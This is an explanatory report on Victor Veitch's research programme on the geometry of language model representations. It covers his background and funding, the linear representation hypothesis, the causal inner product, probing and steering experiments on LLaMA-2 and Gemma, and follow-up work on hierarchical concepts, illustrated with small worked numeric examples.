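# Victor Veitch's research programme on the foundations of language model representations

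## Who is Victor Veitch, and why does this research look for foundations?

Victor Veitch is a statistician at the University of Chicago who also works at Google DeepMind. With students and coauthors, Veitch studies how language models represent ideas. A language model is a neural network that turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to compute how likely each possible next word is. Many researchers believe that familiar ideas, such as the sex of the person under discussion or the language of a text, correspond to directions in the space of those vectors. If so, one could detect an idea from a model's vector, and perhaps change the model's behaviour by shifting the vector in the corresponding direction. Veitch's group tries to work out precisely what this belief means and when it holds. It uses geometry and causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the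 effects of interventions. The work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

Veitch started in theoretical physics and worked on quantum computing at the University of Waterloo before moving to statistics. Veitch earned a doctorate at Toronto under Daniel Roy, with a thesis that won the Pierre Robillard award for the best statistics thesis in Canada. Veitch then held a postdoctoral post at Columbia with the groups of David Blei and Peter Orbanz, according to the University of Chicago's *Victor Veitch*, a staff biography of July 2023. In April 2020 Veitch announced on X that the Chicago professorship would begin the next January, with a research job at Google until then. Veitch kept a role with Google's causality group after the move to Chicago, and Veitch's X profile now lists Google DeepMind.

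### Stated reasons

Veitch explains most directly why AI safety matters to him in *Victor Veitch*, an undated interview page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks. He calls it "plausible that we can achieve strong AI in the near-term future", expects this to have a major effect on the rest of human history, and concludes that people should get it right. He doesn't say how many years "near-term" means. He adds that, as a bonus, safety work leads to problems that matter for understanding machine learning in general. This second motive is relevant because much of the group's work is theory that someone with no worries about AI might have written.

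In the same answers, Veitch argues that any future AI system will need causal reasoning, because sound decisions seem to depend on the causal structure of the world. He concludes that researchers should find out how to build it in and how it affects trustworthiness. He adds a nearer-term reason, which is that causal tools help explain failures under domain shift, when a model is given data that differ in some apparently harmless way from its training data. The first argument is brief and concerns what AI systems ought to contain. The later work on language models hardly relies on it. That work uses causal vocabulary to describe what existing models already contain, which requires a smaller claim that is easier to defend.

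Around the time of the appointment, Veitch gave an interview for the University of Chicago article *Victor Veitch, First UChicago Data Science Faculty, Builds “Safe and Credible” AI*. In it he calls aligning AI with human values "one of the most important problems facing humanity today". He distinguishes this goal from imitating people, saying that good behaviour by human standards, in the long term, "doesn't mean human-like decisions at all". He also complains that predictive models "often do a great job for really stupid reasons". The journalist adds that an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, encouraged Veitch to focus on improving machine learning, and that causal methods might even stave off a malevolent AI. These last two claims are in the journalist's words, and Veitch might put them differently.

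Outside the papers, the public record of Veitch's views from 2025 and 2026 is thin and technical. In February 2026 he wrote on X that the group's newest paper had "dramatically changed my understanding" of how to think about models' internal representations. The abstract of his June talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto (Veitch, 2026, in *The Geometry of Representations in Artificial Intelligence*) is about the geometric structure that follows from how models compute probabilities and combine concepts. Neither the post nor the abstract discusses AI timelines or regulation, and his older statements are not enough to infer his current views on them.

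### Coauthors and funding

Doctoral students lead most of the work. Kiho Park, a statistics student under Veitch, is first author of the three main papers on geometry. The first, released in November 2023, formally stated the idea of concepts as directions, and its sequel covered categories and hierarchies. The third is *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), by Park, Nief and colleagues. The University of Chicago (2026) scheduled Park's dissertation defence for 23 April 2026. Yo Joong Choe, whose affiliation on the latest paper is the business school INSEAD, worked on all three, and Todd Nief of Chicago joined for the latest. Yibo Jiang, a computer scientist, studied why training produces such directions. In the dissertation, *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations*, Jiang (2025) thanks Veitch as adviser and Bryon Aragam as a close collaborator. Zihao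 Wang, also Veitch's student as of October 2024 according to Wang's résumé, *Zihao Wang*, worked on controlling image generators, on rewards for training language models, and on whether a successful edit to one part of a model shows that a behaviour is located there. Lin Gui works with Jingshu Wang on statistical inference and with Veitch on alignment, as Gui explains in *Lin Gui*. The joint papers in Gui's *Publications* include one on best-of-n sampling, in which a model drafts several answers and keeps the best. David Reber, another of Veitch's advisees, asks in a University of Chicago profile what it means to locate a human concept inside a model and how anyone could validate such a claim. Reber is motivated by safety, particularly monitoring deception and long-term planning.

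Some of the money came from AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, included Veitch in an April 2022 round totalling $14,459,002. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Veitch under techniques for enhancing human feedback but gives no individual amount, so it doesn't show who funded the geometry papers. Google's involvement is clearest in the alignment work. Wang developed the reward methods as a student researcher at Google DeepMind between June 2023 and January 2024, and the paper on them, with Veitch as last author, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The 2026 softmax paper lists Chicago as Veitch's only affiliation.

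### The causal starting point

"All applied problems in data science are problems of causal inference," Veitch told the university's interviewer. Veitch's early projects used machine learning to estimate causal effects. In one, Veitch and collaborators analysed transcripts from Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message, to find out which approaches help a person through a crisis. A second line of work used causal ideas to make predictive models behave better. This work led to the research on language models.

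A 2021 paper by Veitch, Alexander D'Amour, Steve Yadlowsky and Jacob Eisenstein gives a small example of the approach. A sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, should give "Alice rules!" and "Bob rules!" the same label. If it doesn't, it has learned a spurious correlation between names and sentiment from its training data. Veitch observed at the time that people recognize such correlations when they see them, but that ad hoc tests of this kind are hard to connect to standard practice.

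To address this, the paper calls a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to a factor Z, here the name, if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. Real data rarely contain both versions of a text, so the definition has to imply a condition that can be tested on ordinary data. The right condition depends on the direction of cause and effect. A reviewer's opinion causes the review, whereas a review causes readers' verdicts on how helpful it is, so the two cases call for different training penalties. In 2022, Wang and Veitch reached a related conclusion about a family of methods meant to withstand domain shift. In Wang's summary, the methods' effectiveness depends critically on the causal structure of the data.

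Veitch's work on language models also involves changing one thing while holding the rest fixed, but applies this to a model's output. The change in the Alice and Bob example should make no difference, whereas here Veitch looks for a change that makes exactly one difference, such as turning "king" into "queen".

### How a language model chooses the next word

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a single vector, the *context embedding* λ. It also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, the token's *unembedding vector* γ. To score a token, the model multiplies λ and γ coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products (the dot product, λ·γ). The *softmax* rule then turns scores into probabilities:

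P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ·γ(y′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens y′ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

An invented model with two coordinates and three tokens illustrates the consequences. The text "The ruler of the kingdom is a" has λ = (1, 2), and the tokens have γ(king) = (1, 1), γ(queen) = (0, 1) and γ(child) = (0, 0). Their scores are 3, 2 and 0, and softmax gives "king" a probability of about 70%.

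The *logit* is the logarithm of the odds of one outcome against another. For "king" against "queen", the softmax denominator cancels, so the logit is λ·(γ(king) − γ(queen)). The difference between the two unembedding vectors is (1, 0), so in this model the logit is the first coordinate of λ. That coordinate is 1, which makes the odds e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. We can therefore read the concept male or female from the context embedding with a linear rule.

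In a real model nobody knows the rule in advance, so researchers estimate it. They collect vectors from texts in which they know whether the concept is present and fit a *linear probe*, usually by logistic regression: P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b). Here W = 1 means that the concept is present, β is the fitted direction, b is an offset, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A probe only measures, but researchers can also intervene by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of some vector, often β, to λ and letting the model continue from there. The table shows two attempts to steer the invented model from "king" to "queen".

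| Context embedding | "king" | "queen" | "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the original | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| (−1, 2), pushed along the probe direction only | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| (−1, 3), pushed along both axes | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |

Both attempts reverse the odds of "king" against "queen". The first also makes an off-target change: it more than doubles the probability of "child", a word that has nothing to do with being male or female. The second attempt avoids this, but the probe alone does not show that the extra push along the second axis is needed. Researchers also probe and steer the vectors in a model's earlier layers, where the softmax formula no longer directly links the vector to the output.

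### Why foundations

Real models have thousands of coordinates and tens of thousands of tokens, and probing and steering them has had mixed results. In the introduction to the softmax paper, Park and colleagues call the methods "often brittle" and say they have usually not been competitive with fine-tuning (training the model further). They take this as a sign that researchers do not yet understand the linear structure well enough. They point in particular to the habit of assuming, often without saying so, that the space of representations is flat, so that ordinary distances and angles are meaningful. Four people wrote the paper, so it is better evidence of the group's position than of Veitch's own, though it is consistent with what he has said alone.

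The wrong geometry is not the only possible explanation for brittle methods. They would also be brittle if many concepts had no stable direction to begin with, and then a better geometry would not help. But the group's explanation is testable, which counts in its favour. If the wrong geometry is to blame, steering with the right one should cause fewer off-target changes, and the paper derives a method for doing this and tries it on working models.

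Veitch had already argued for going back to definitions in December 2023, in a short talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, was about the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in a vector space. Veitch calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". He says he set out to learn whether it was true, but soon gave that up to work out "what it even means".

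The literature contained at least three meanings of "linear" for a concept in a model's representations. The oldest comes from word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" runs parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". In the second, a concept is linear if logistic regression can predict it from the representation, for instance whether the output will be English or French. In the third, a concept is linear if adding some vector to a representation changes that concept and no other. Veitch argues that these meanings have no obvious connection. A logistic regression probe might succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the concept, and adding the probe's direction to the representation could then leave the concept unchanged.

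To compare the meanings, Veitch first had to define a concept, and the definition draws on the causal background. A concept here is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation to affect the output. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in sex. Veitch is explicit that concepts in this sense need no special status for the model and are just things that people can articulate, so the theory doesn't have to settle whether a model really has the concept of sex. But the definition is clearest where clean pairs of words exist, and it is hard to think of two words that differ only in whether the speaker is being deceptive, which is the sort of thing Reber hopes to monitor.

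After giving this definition, Veitch sketched a result that connects two kinds of concept direction. Context embeddings and unembedding vectors are in different spaces, so a concept can have a direction in each. Because of the softmax rule, the direction among the unembedding vectors acts as a probe, and the direction among the context embeddings acts as a steering vector. An inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, links the two directions. It is chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, like sex and language, are at right angles.

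## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept linearly?

Veitch distinguished three meanings of linear representation: a direction that word pairs share, a linear probe and a steering vector. They are easy to confuse because a computer stores each as a list of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probe weights and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates, so equating them requires a further assumption. Confusing them has practical consequences, such as the off-target change to "child" in the invented three-word model.

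In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) formally defined the three ideas and proved how they connect. They took their definition of a concept from the group's earlier work on image generators.

### Concepts as causes of the output

In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) study diffusion models, which make a picture from a text prompt by removing random noise in small steps. They imagine a person who looks at a picture, forms a summary of what matters in it, and writes a caption from the summary. They define a concept as any variable that can be computed from this summary, so "contains a mathematician" is a concept but "pixel 14 is red" isn't. They treat a prompt as a probability distribution over concepts, since a prompt such as "a person" leaves the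 person's sex open.

Wang and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if one could generate the visual features of each without knowing the value of the other. Sex and species are not causally separable, because male deer have antlers and men don't.

At every step, a diffusion model computes a *score*, ∇ log p(y | x), which is the direction in which a small change to the picture y would most increase its log-probability given the prompt x. If two concepts are separable, this probability has a separate factor for each, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each concept adds its own component to the score. The component for sex is the score for "a woman" minus the score for "a man". One can replace it with the corresponding component from another prompt and leave the rest of the score unchanged.

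The group tried this on the image generator Stable Diffusion with 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters judged concept algebra the most faithful about 48% of the time. They chose direct prompting for the combination 16% of the time, and an older method that adds scores without isolating a component another 16%. They rejected all three in the remaining 20%. When the group tried to edit sex across deer and humans, the method failed, as the theory predicts. This is only one example of failure, but it is useful because a method that worked equally well on inseparable concepts would have cast doubt on the explanation.

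Park and colleagues applied the definition to language. They define a concept W as a hidden variable that the context influences and that influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values, and assume that the value can be determined from the next word. If W is male⇒female, then W = 0 for "king" and W = 1 for "queen". They write the two members of a counterfactual pair as Y(0) and Y(1).

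The definition of causal separability also becomes simpler. Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if the output Y(w, z) is well defined for every combination of their values. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are the outputs for the four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian aren't, because a word can't switch to both languages at once.

### Reading a concept and changing it

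A vector γ_W is an *unembedding representation* of a concept W if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ_W. This is the word2vec idea with the added requirement that the multiple be positive, so that male⇒female and female⇒male point in opposite directions.

Suppose now that the next word is one member of a pair. As in the three-word model, the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

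log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ·γ_W,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. This is the paper's Theorem 2.2, and it makes γ_W a linear probe. The same direction gives the logit for "queen" against "king" and for "reine" against "roi", with only the scale differing. The proof is very short, and almost all of the substance lies in the premise that the pairs share a direction, which only experiments can establish.

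Unlike a fitted probe, γ_W does not pick up things that are merely correlated with the concept, because each pair holds everything else fixed. Park and colleagues suggest that one might view it as an ideal probe. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the formal account does not cover the usual practice of learning both the direction and a threshold from labelled examples. A fitted probe could be accurate without pointing along γ_W.

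Steering requires a direction among the context embeddings. Park and colleagues start from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context makes W = 1 more likely, but once W is known, it leaves the probabilities of every separable concept Z unchanged. W has an *embedding representation* λ_W if the step between any two such contexts is a positive multiple of λ_W. Together with Theorem 2.2, this gives two conditions:

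λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z separable from W.

For a pair of words that differs in W, adding cλ_W to λ changes the logit by αc λ_W·γ_W, which grows with c, but the logit for a pair that differs in Z doesn't change, because λ_W·γ_Z is zero. So λ_W is a steering vector (Theorem 2.5). Adding it raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". The theorem covers only the odds within these pairs, so the probabilities of other words can still change.

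### Why training does not fix the angles

Each concept now has two directions, one in each space. Converting one into the other would be useful because γ_W is easy to estimate from word lists, while prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. Researchers also like to compare concepts by the angle between their directions. Both tasks need an inner product, which the training objective does not specify.

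To see this, take any invertible matrix A. Replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ, and every context embedding λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Every score stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ.

Hence no probability changes. Since the training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, it can't favour one version over the other.

Four invented unembedding vectors make the problem visible:

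| Word | γ | Aγ, with A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the original coordinates, the step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes, so the angle between them is 45°. After the change of coordinates, the words sit at the corners of a square and the angle is 90°. If the context embeddings are adjusted to match, the two models would produce exactly the same text, so the model's behavior doesn't determine the angle.

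Parallel lines, by contrast, stay parallel whatever A is. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model that produces a given next-token distribution or in none. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that representations in a large family of models are determined up to a linear transformation, and found that trained models come closer to this ideal as the models and datasets grow. We therefore need an inner product to ask how similar two concepts are, but not to ask whether a concept has a direction.

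### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues base the geometry on a requirement about meaning. A *causal inner product* ⟨·,·⟩_C is one for which ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. They stipulate this condition, which Veitch described in the 2023 talk as something "that we're going to input".

A causal inner product lets us treat the two kinds of direction as one. Any inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb for some symmetric positive definite matrix M. If the inner product is causal, then Mγ_W points along λ_W (Theorem 3.2), so M turns probes into steering vectors. To see why, note that Mγ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and, because the inner product is causal, a dot product of zero with every separable γ_Z. Those are the two conditions for λ_W, and only one direction meets them if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. Yao and colleagues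 show that something like M is necessary because no nonzero conversion rule is consistent with every invertible change of coordinates.

One could in principle find M by collecting many concepts and solving for an inner product that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and instead assume that, for separable concepts W and Z, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent when a token is drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, if you learn that a random token is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only that the two quantities are uncorrelated. The token has to be drawn from the vocabulary because in ordinary text, being French could well be correlated with referring to a man.

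Let d be the number of coordinates, and suppose that d mutually separable concepts span the space. Theorem 3.4 then states that

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D.

The columns of G are the concept directions, scaled to length one under the causal inner product. Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. Orthogonality supplies d(d − 1)/2 equations, but M has d more unknowns than that, so the d diagonal entries of D remain free. The authors say they have no principle for choosing these entries. They set D to the identity matrix, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this matrix without listing any concepts.

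For the four words above, the covariance matrix is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is

M = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]].

Multiplying M by the language direction (1, 1) gives (0, 4), whose dot product with the sex direction (1, 0) is zero. The two directions are therefore orthogonal under M, though their ordinary dot product is 1. The steering vector for sex is M(1, 0) = (4, −4), and it does what Theorem 2.5 requires:

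| Added to λ | Change in the queen–king logit | Change in the roi–king logit |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −4), the steering vector | +4 | 0 |
| (1, 0), the sex direction itself | +1 | +1 |

Adding the sex direction itself would push the model towards French as strongly as towards female words. The independence assumption also holds exactly in this example, because the steering vector for sex has dot products 0, 4, 0 and 4 with the four words, the one for language has 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the two lists are uncorrelated.

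The theory leaves the choice of D open, and how similar two overlapping concepts look depends partly on that choice. If we replace the 8 in M with 5 in the example, sex and language remain orthogonal, and their steering vectors keep their directions. But the angle between the sex direction and the step from "king" to "reine", which changes both concepts, drops from 45° to about 27°.

The method is equivalent to changing coordinates so that the ordinary dot product equals the causal inner product. In the new coordinates, the probe and the steering vector for each concept point the same way. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this is *whitening*, a linear change of coordinates that gives the unembedding vectors equal variance in every direction. In the example, whitening produces the square from the table, at twice the size.

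### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per vector. For a model of that size, Theorem 3.4 assumes 4,096 mutually separable concepts. The experiments covered 27, so they can support the method but include far too few concepts to check its premises.

Most of the concepts, such as verb forms, plurals, opposites and capitals, came from a standard collection of word analogies. The researchers added four pairs of languages and the contrast between common words and their rarer synonyms. They estimated each γ_W by averaging the differences between the two words in each of its counterfactual pairs. To test whether the pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the others, and projected the omitted difference onto it. For comparison, they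 also projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs.

For 26 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with the concept direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This may be because thing⇒part isn't a single factor of variation: a bus has many parts, and the relation of seats to a bus has little in common with that of other parts to their wholes. The evidence is also uneven, with 63 pairs for plurals, 11 for male⇒female and only 4 for the possessive pronouns.

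Most of the inner products between concept directions were near zero, and the larger ones tended to occur among related concepts, such as the verb forms or the languages. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules while German capitalizes all nouns. The estimate of M uses no information about concepts, so this pattern was not built in by hand, but critics object that whitening makes most directions nearly orthogonal anyway.

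The ordinary inner product did surprisingly well on LLaMA-2 too. It made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, which the paper tentatively attributes to the way training starts or to some implicit preference for evenly spread vectors. It did worse in some cases, making the direction for common and rare words overlap with many unrelated concepts and English⇒French look unrelated to the other language pairs. On Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the semantic structure, while the causal one still worked. This may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens, which could make the origin of the space meaningful.

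The paper also checks the independence assumption by plotting λ_W·γ against λ_Z·γ for every token. The plot shows no correlation for sex and English⇒French, but a clear one for two related verb forms. With D set to the identity, however, this correlation equals the causal inner product of the two concepts, so the plot repeats the orthogonality result rather than adding a separate check.

The probe experiment is a stronger test because it moves from words to passages. It used a French⇒Spanish direction estimated from the unembedding vectors of 35 word pairs, such as "année" and "año", with no fitting to passages. The test was to compute the dot product of this direction with the context embeddings of random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, which were not translations of each other. As predicted, the dot products were mostly negative for French passages and mostly positive for Spanish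 ones, while the male⇒female direction did not separate the languages.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested steering on 15 prompts for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", adding increasing multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the context embedding. Adding the male⇒female vector raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" and barely changed that of "King" relative to "king". Adding the vector for capitalization raised "King" relative to "king" and barely changed "queen" relative to "king". The French⇒Spanish vector didn't change either much. With the male⇒female vector, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the" at half the maximum strength. At maximum strength, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and "king" was no longer among them.

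Another prompt, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", gave a less clear result. With steering at half strength, the top token was "her", which the authors count as a sign of the female concept. But "her" had already ranked fourth before steering, most likely as the beginning of "hereditary". If so, steering promoted part of a word unrelated to women.

### Limits of the formal account

The authors say this kind of ambiguity adds noise that they can't remove. The French words "bas" and "est" are also the first pieces of "basalt" and "estuary", and each token has only one unembedding vector for all its uses. Other words have no vector of their own. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the experiments couldn't include it.

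Several groups have tried to avoid the restriction to single tokens. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) drop the unembedding vectors and estimate concept directions from differences between a model's internal activations. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes a word as a set of linearly independent vectors, one for each token, and reports that over 99% of the words examined fit this description.

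The restriction to concepts with two values is harder to remove, because the definition requires a concept to have an opposite. Lee and colleagues give the example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it makes the model write about the bridge, but the bridge has no counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen".

Finally, the theorems apply only to the last layer, because they rely on the softmax formula. Lee and colleagues report that in experiments, linear structure is usually clearest and steering most effective in the middle layers, and that nobody has yet explained why. Park and colleagues left those layers to future work. The causal inner product applies the same matrix M at every point of the space, and in the 2026 softmax paper Park and colleagues conclude that no such flat geometry can capture the semantic structure,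 even at the last layer.

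## Does the geometry reflect meaning, and what have other researchers made of it?

The theorems about probes and steering vectors assume that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In LLaMA-2 this was roughly true for 26 of 27 concepts, but the theorems don't explain why training should make it true. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the probabilities a model has to learn and partly to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in whichever direction reduces its error fastest.

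### Why training might make the steps parallel

Jiang and colleagues work with a simplified language in which every token is a unique list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not sex. Predicting the next token then means predicting the open concepts from the settled ones.

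Some contexts leave sex open. If the odds of female against male are the same in all of them, whatever the other concepts are, and the model has learned these odds, then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) for every such context embedding λ. The two differences are therefore equal, and so parallel, within the space that these embeddings span. The odds are constant if sex is independent of every other concept. That is a strong assumption, since in real text the odds of "queen" against "king" surely differ from those of "actress" against "actor".

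The second argument concerns contexts that determine whether the next word is male or female. In the simplified language, "king" should have probability zero after a context that calls for a female word. Softmax can only approach zero, which it does as λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) grows without limit. The difference vector γ(queen) − γ(king) could grow in many directions to achieve this. With the context embeddings held fixed, this is the same problem as training a linear classifier with an exponential loss. Earlier research had shown that gradient descent then converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Researchers call such a preference an *implicit bias* because the loss doesn't require it. The contexts are the same for every male–female pair, so all the difference vectors turn towards the same direction, and the cosine between any two (1 for parallel, 0 for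 a right angle) tends to 1.

If gradient descent also trains the context embeddings, and the vectors start orthogonal and equally long, the steps between contexts become parallel to the steps between words. This may help explain why the ordinary inner product did so well on LLaMA-2, since the optimizer and the starting point can influence angles that the objective doesn't determine. But the theorems cover only a small part of training, with one concept and two contexts that specify nothing else.

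The simulations test cases outside the theorems' assumptions. Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts and trained a small model on each. The average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97 in both spaces, and about as high between the spaces. So linearity doesn't require independent concepts, at least in this toy setting. It also held when they left out some contexts or used Adam, a different optimizer.

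For LLaMA-2, the researchers tried to find pairs of contexts that differ in one concept, which the earlier paper had considered hard. They took matching passages from translated books, averaged the differences between their embeddings, and compared the result with the 27 directions estimated from words. The average French–Spanish difference was closer to related word directions than to unrelated ones, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Because the researchers compared absolute values, the test doesn't show whether the context and word directions point the same way or opposite ways.

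A theory of the whole course of training predicts such partial alignment. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, take the cosine between two steps for the same concept and solve for how it changes over time. Their basic model is a two-layer linear network that learns two concepts, say shape and colour. Let ν_x be the strength of the part of the inputs that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to the part that depends on shape alone, and let ν_y be the same ratio for the targets. The cosine for shape ends at

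(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If both ratios are 1/4, this is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if one of the ratios is zero. Yang and colleagues note that next-word prediction may be far from that case, because the target word is sampled from a distribution. With very small initial weights, the cosine can climb almost to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling, so a model could look perfectly linear at any practical stopping point.

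The network uses squared error instead of softmax, so the result doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' theorem. It does show that the degree of linearity depends on the data, the depth of the network and the starting weights. This matters in practice because a shape probe trained only on red objects makes fewer mistakes on blue ones when the cosine is higher. The theory also predicts that common nonlinear functions weaken the alignment. When Yang and colleagues removed one such function from a block of Gemma 4, the steps for all 18 language pairs they tested became more parallel, and probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average.

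### Categories and hierarchies

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal". They call one category subordinate to another if all its words also belong to the other, as with mammals and animals. Their requirement for a steering vector is stricter than before, because adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", it would partly be a mammal vector.

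This requirement gives the vector a length as well as a direction. If ℓ is the animal vector in whitened coordinates, adding it to a context embedding changes the logit difference between "dog" and "eagle" by ℓ·(γ(dog) − γ(eagle)). This change must be zero, so every animal word has the same dot product with ℓ. By the same argument, all the non-animal words share a single dot product with ℓ. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so we can move the origin to make the non-animal dot product zero. We then choose the length of ℓ so that its square equals the dot product of ℓ with each animal word.

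An invented example has the vectors animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1):

| Word | γ | Dot product with animal | with mammal | with bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| eagle | (2, −4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| car | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by 4 each. Both become more likely relative to "car", and the odds between "dog" and "eagle" stay the same.

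The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to animal. This holds in general because the step represents a contrast within the animal category. Its dot product has one value for mammals (1 for "dog"), another for all other animals (−4 for "eagle") and zero for everything else (0 for "car"), so it separates mammals from other animals. The animal vector must not affect that contrast, so the two are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Similar reasoning makes animal orthogonal to the step from mammal to bird.

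Giving the vectors lengths also lets Park and colleagues represent a category with several values as a *polytope*, the shape whose corners are the values' vectors. The polytope is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

They tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, using the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. The noun categories gave largely similar results on LLaMA-3-8B.

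They also computed what adding a parent contrast does to the logits of word pairs:

| Vector added | Mean change for its own pairs | Subordinate contrast | Mean change for the subordinate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 (standard deviation 1.22) |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 (1.54) |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 (1.14) |

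The averages fit the theory well, but the standard deviations show that individual mammal–reptile pairs often move by a whole unit in either direction. The animal vector therefore does change the odds among animals, though not systematically.

Park and colleagues draw a lesson for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They suggest that separate features for animal, mammal and bird would point in nearly the same direction and be hard to separate. (In the invented example, the cosine between mammal and bird is 0.8.) Features for animal, for the step from animal to mammal and for the step from animal to bird would be easier to separate. In 2025 the group used hierarchy in sparse autoencoders.

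### Would nonsense look the same?

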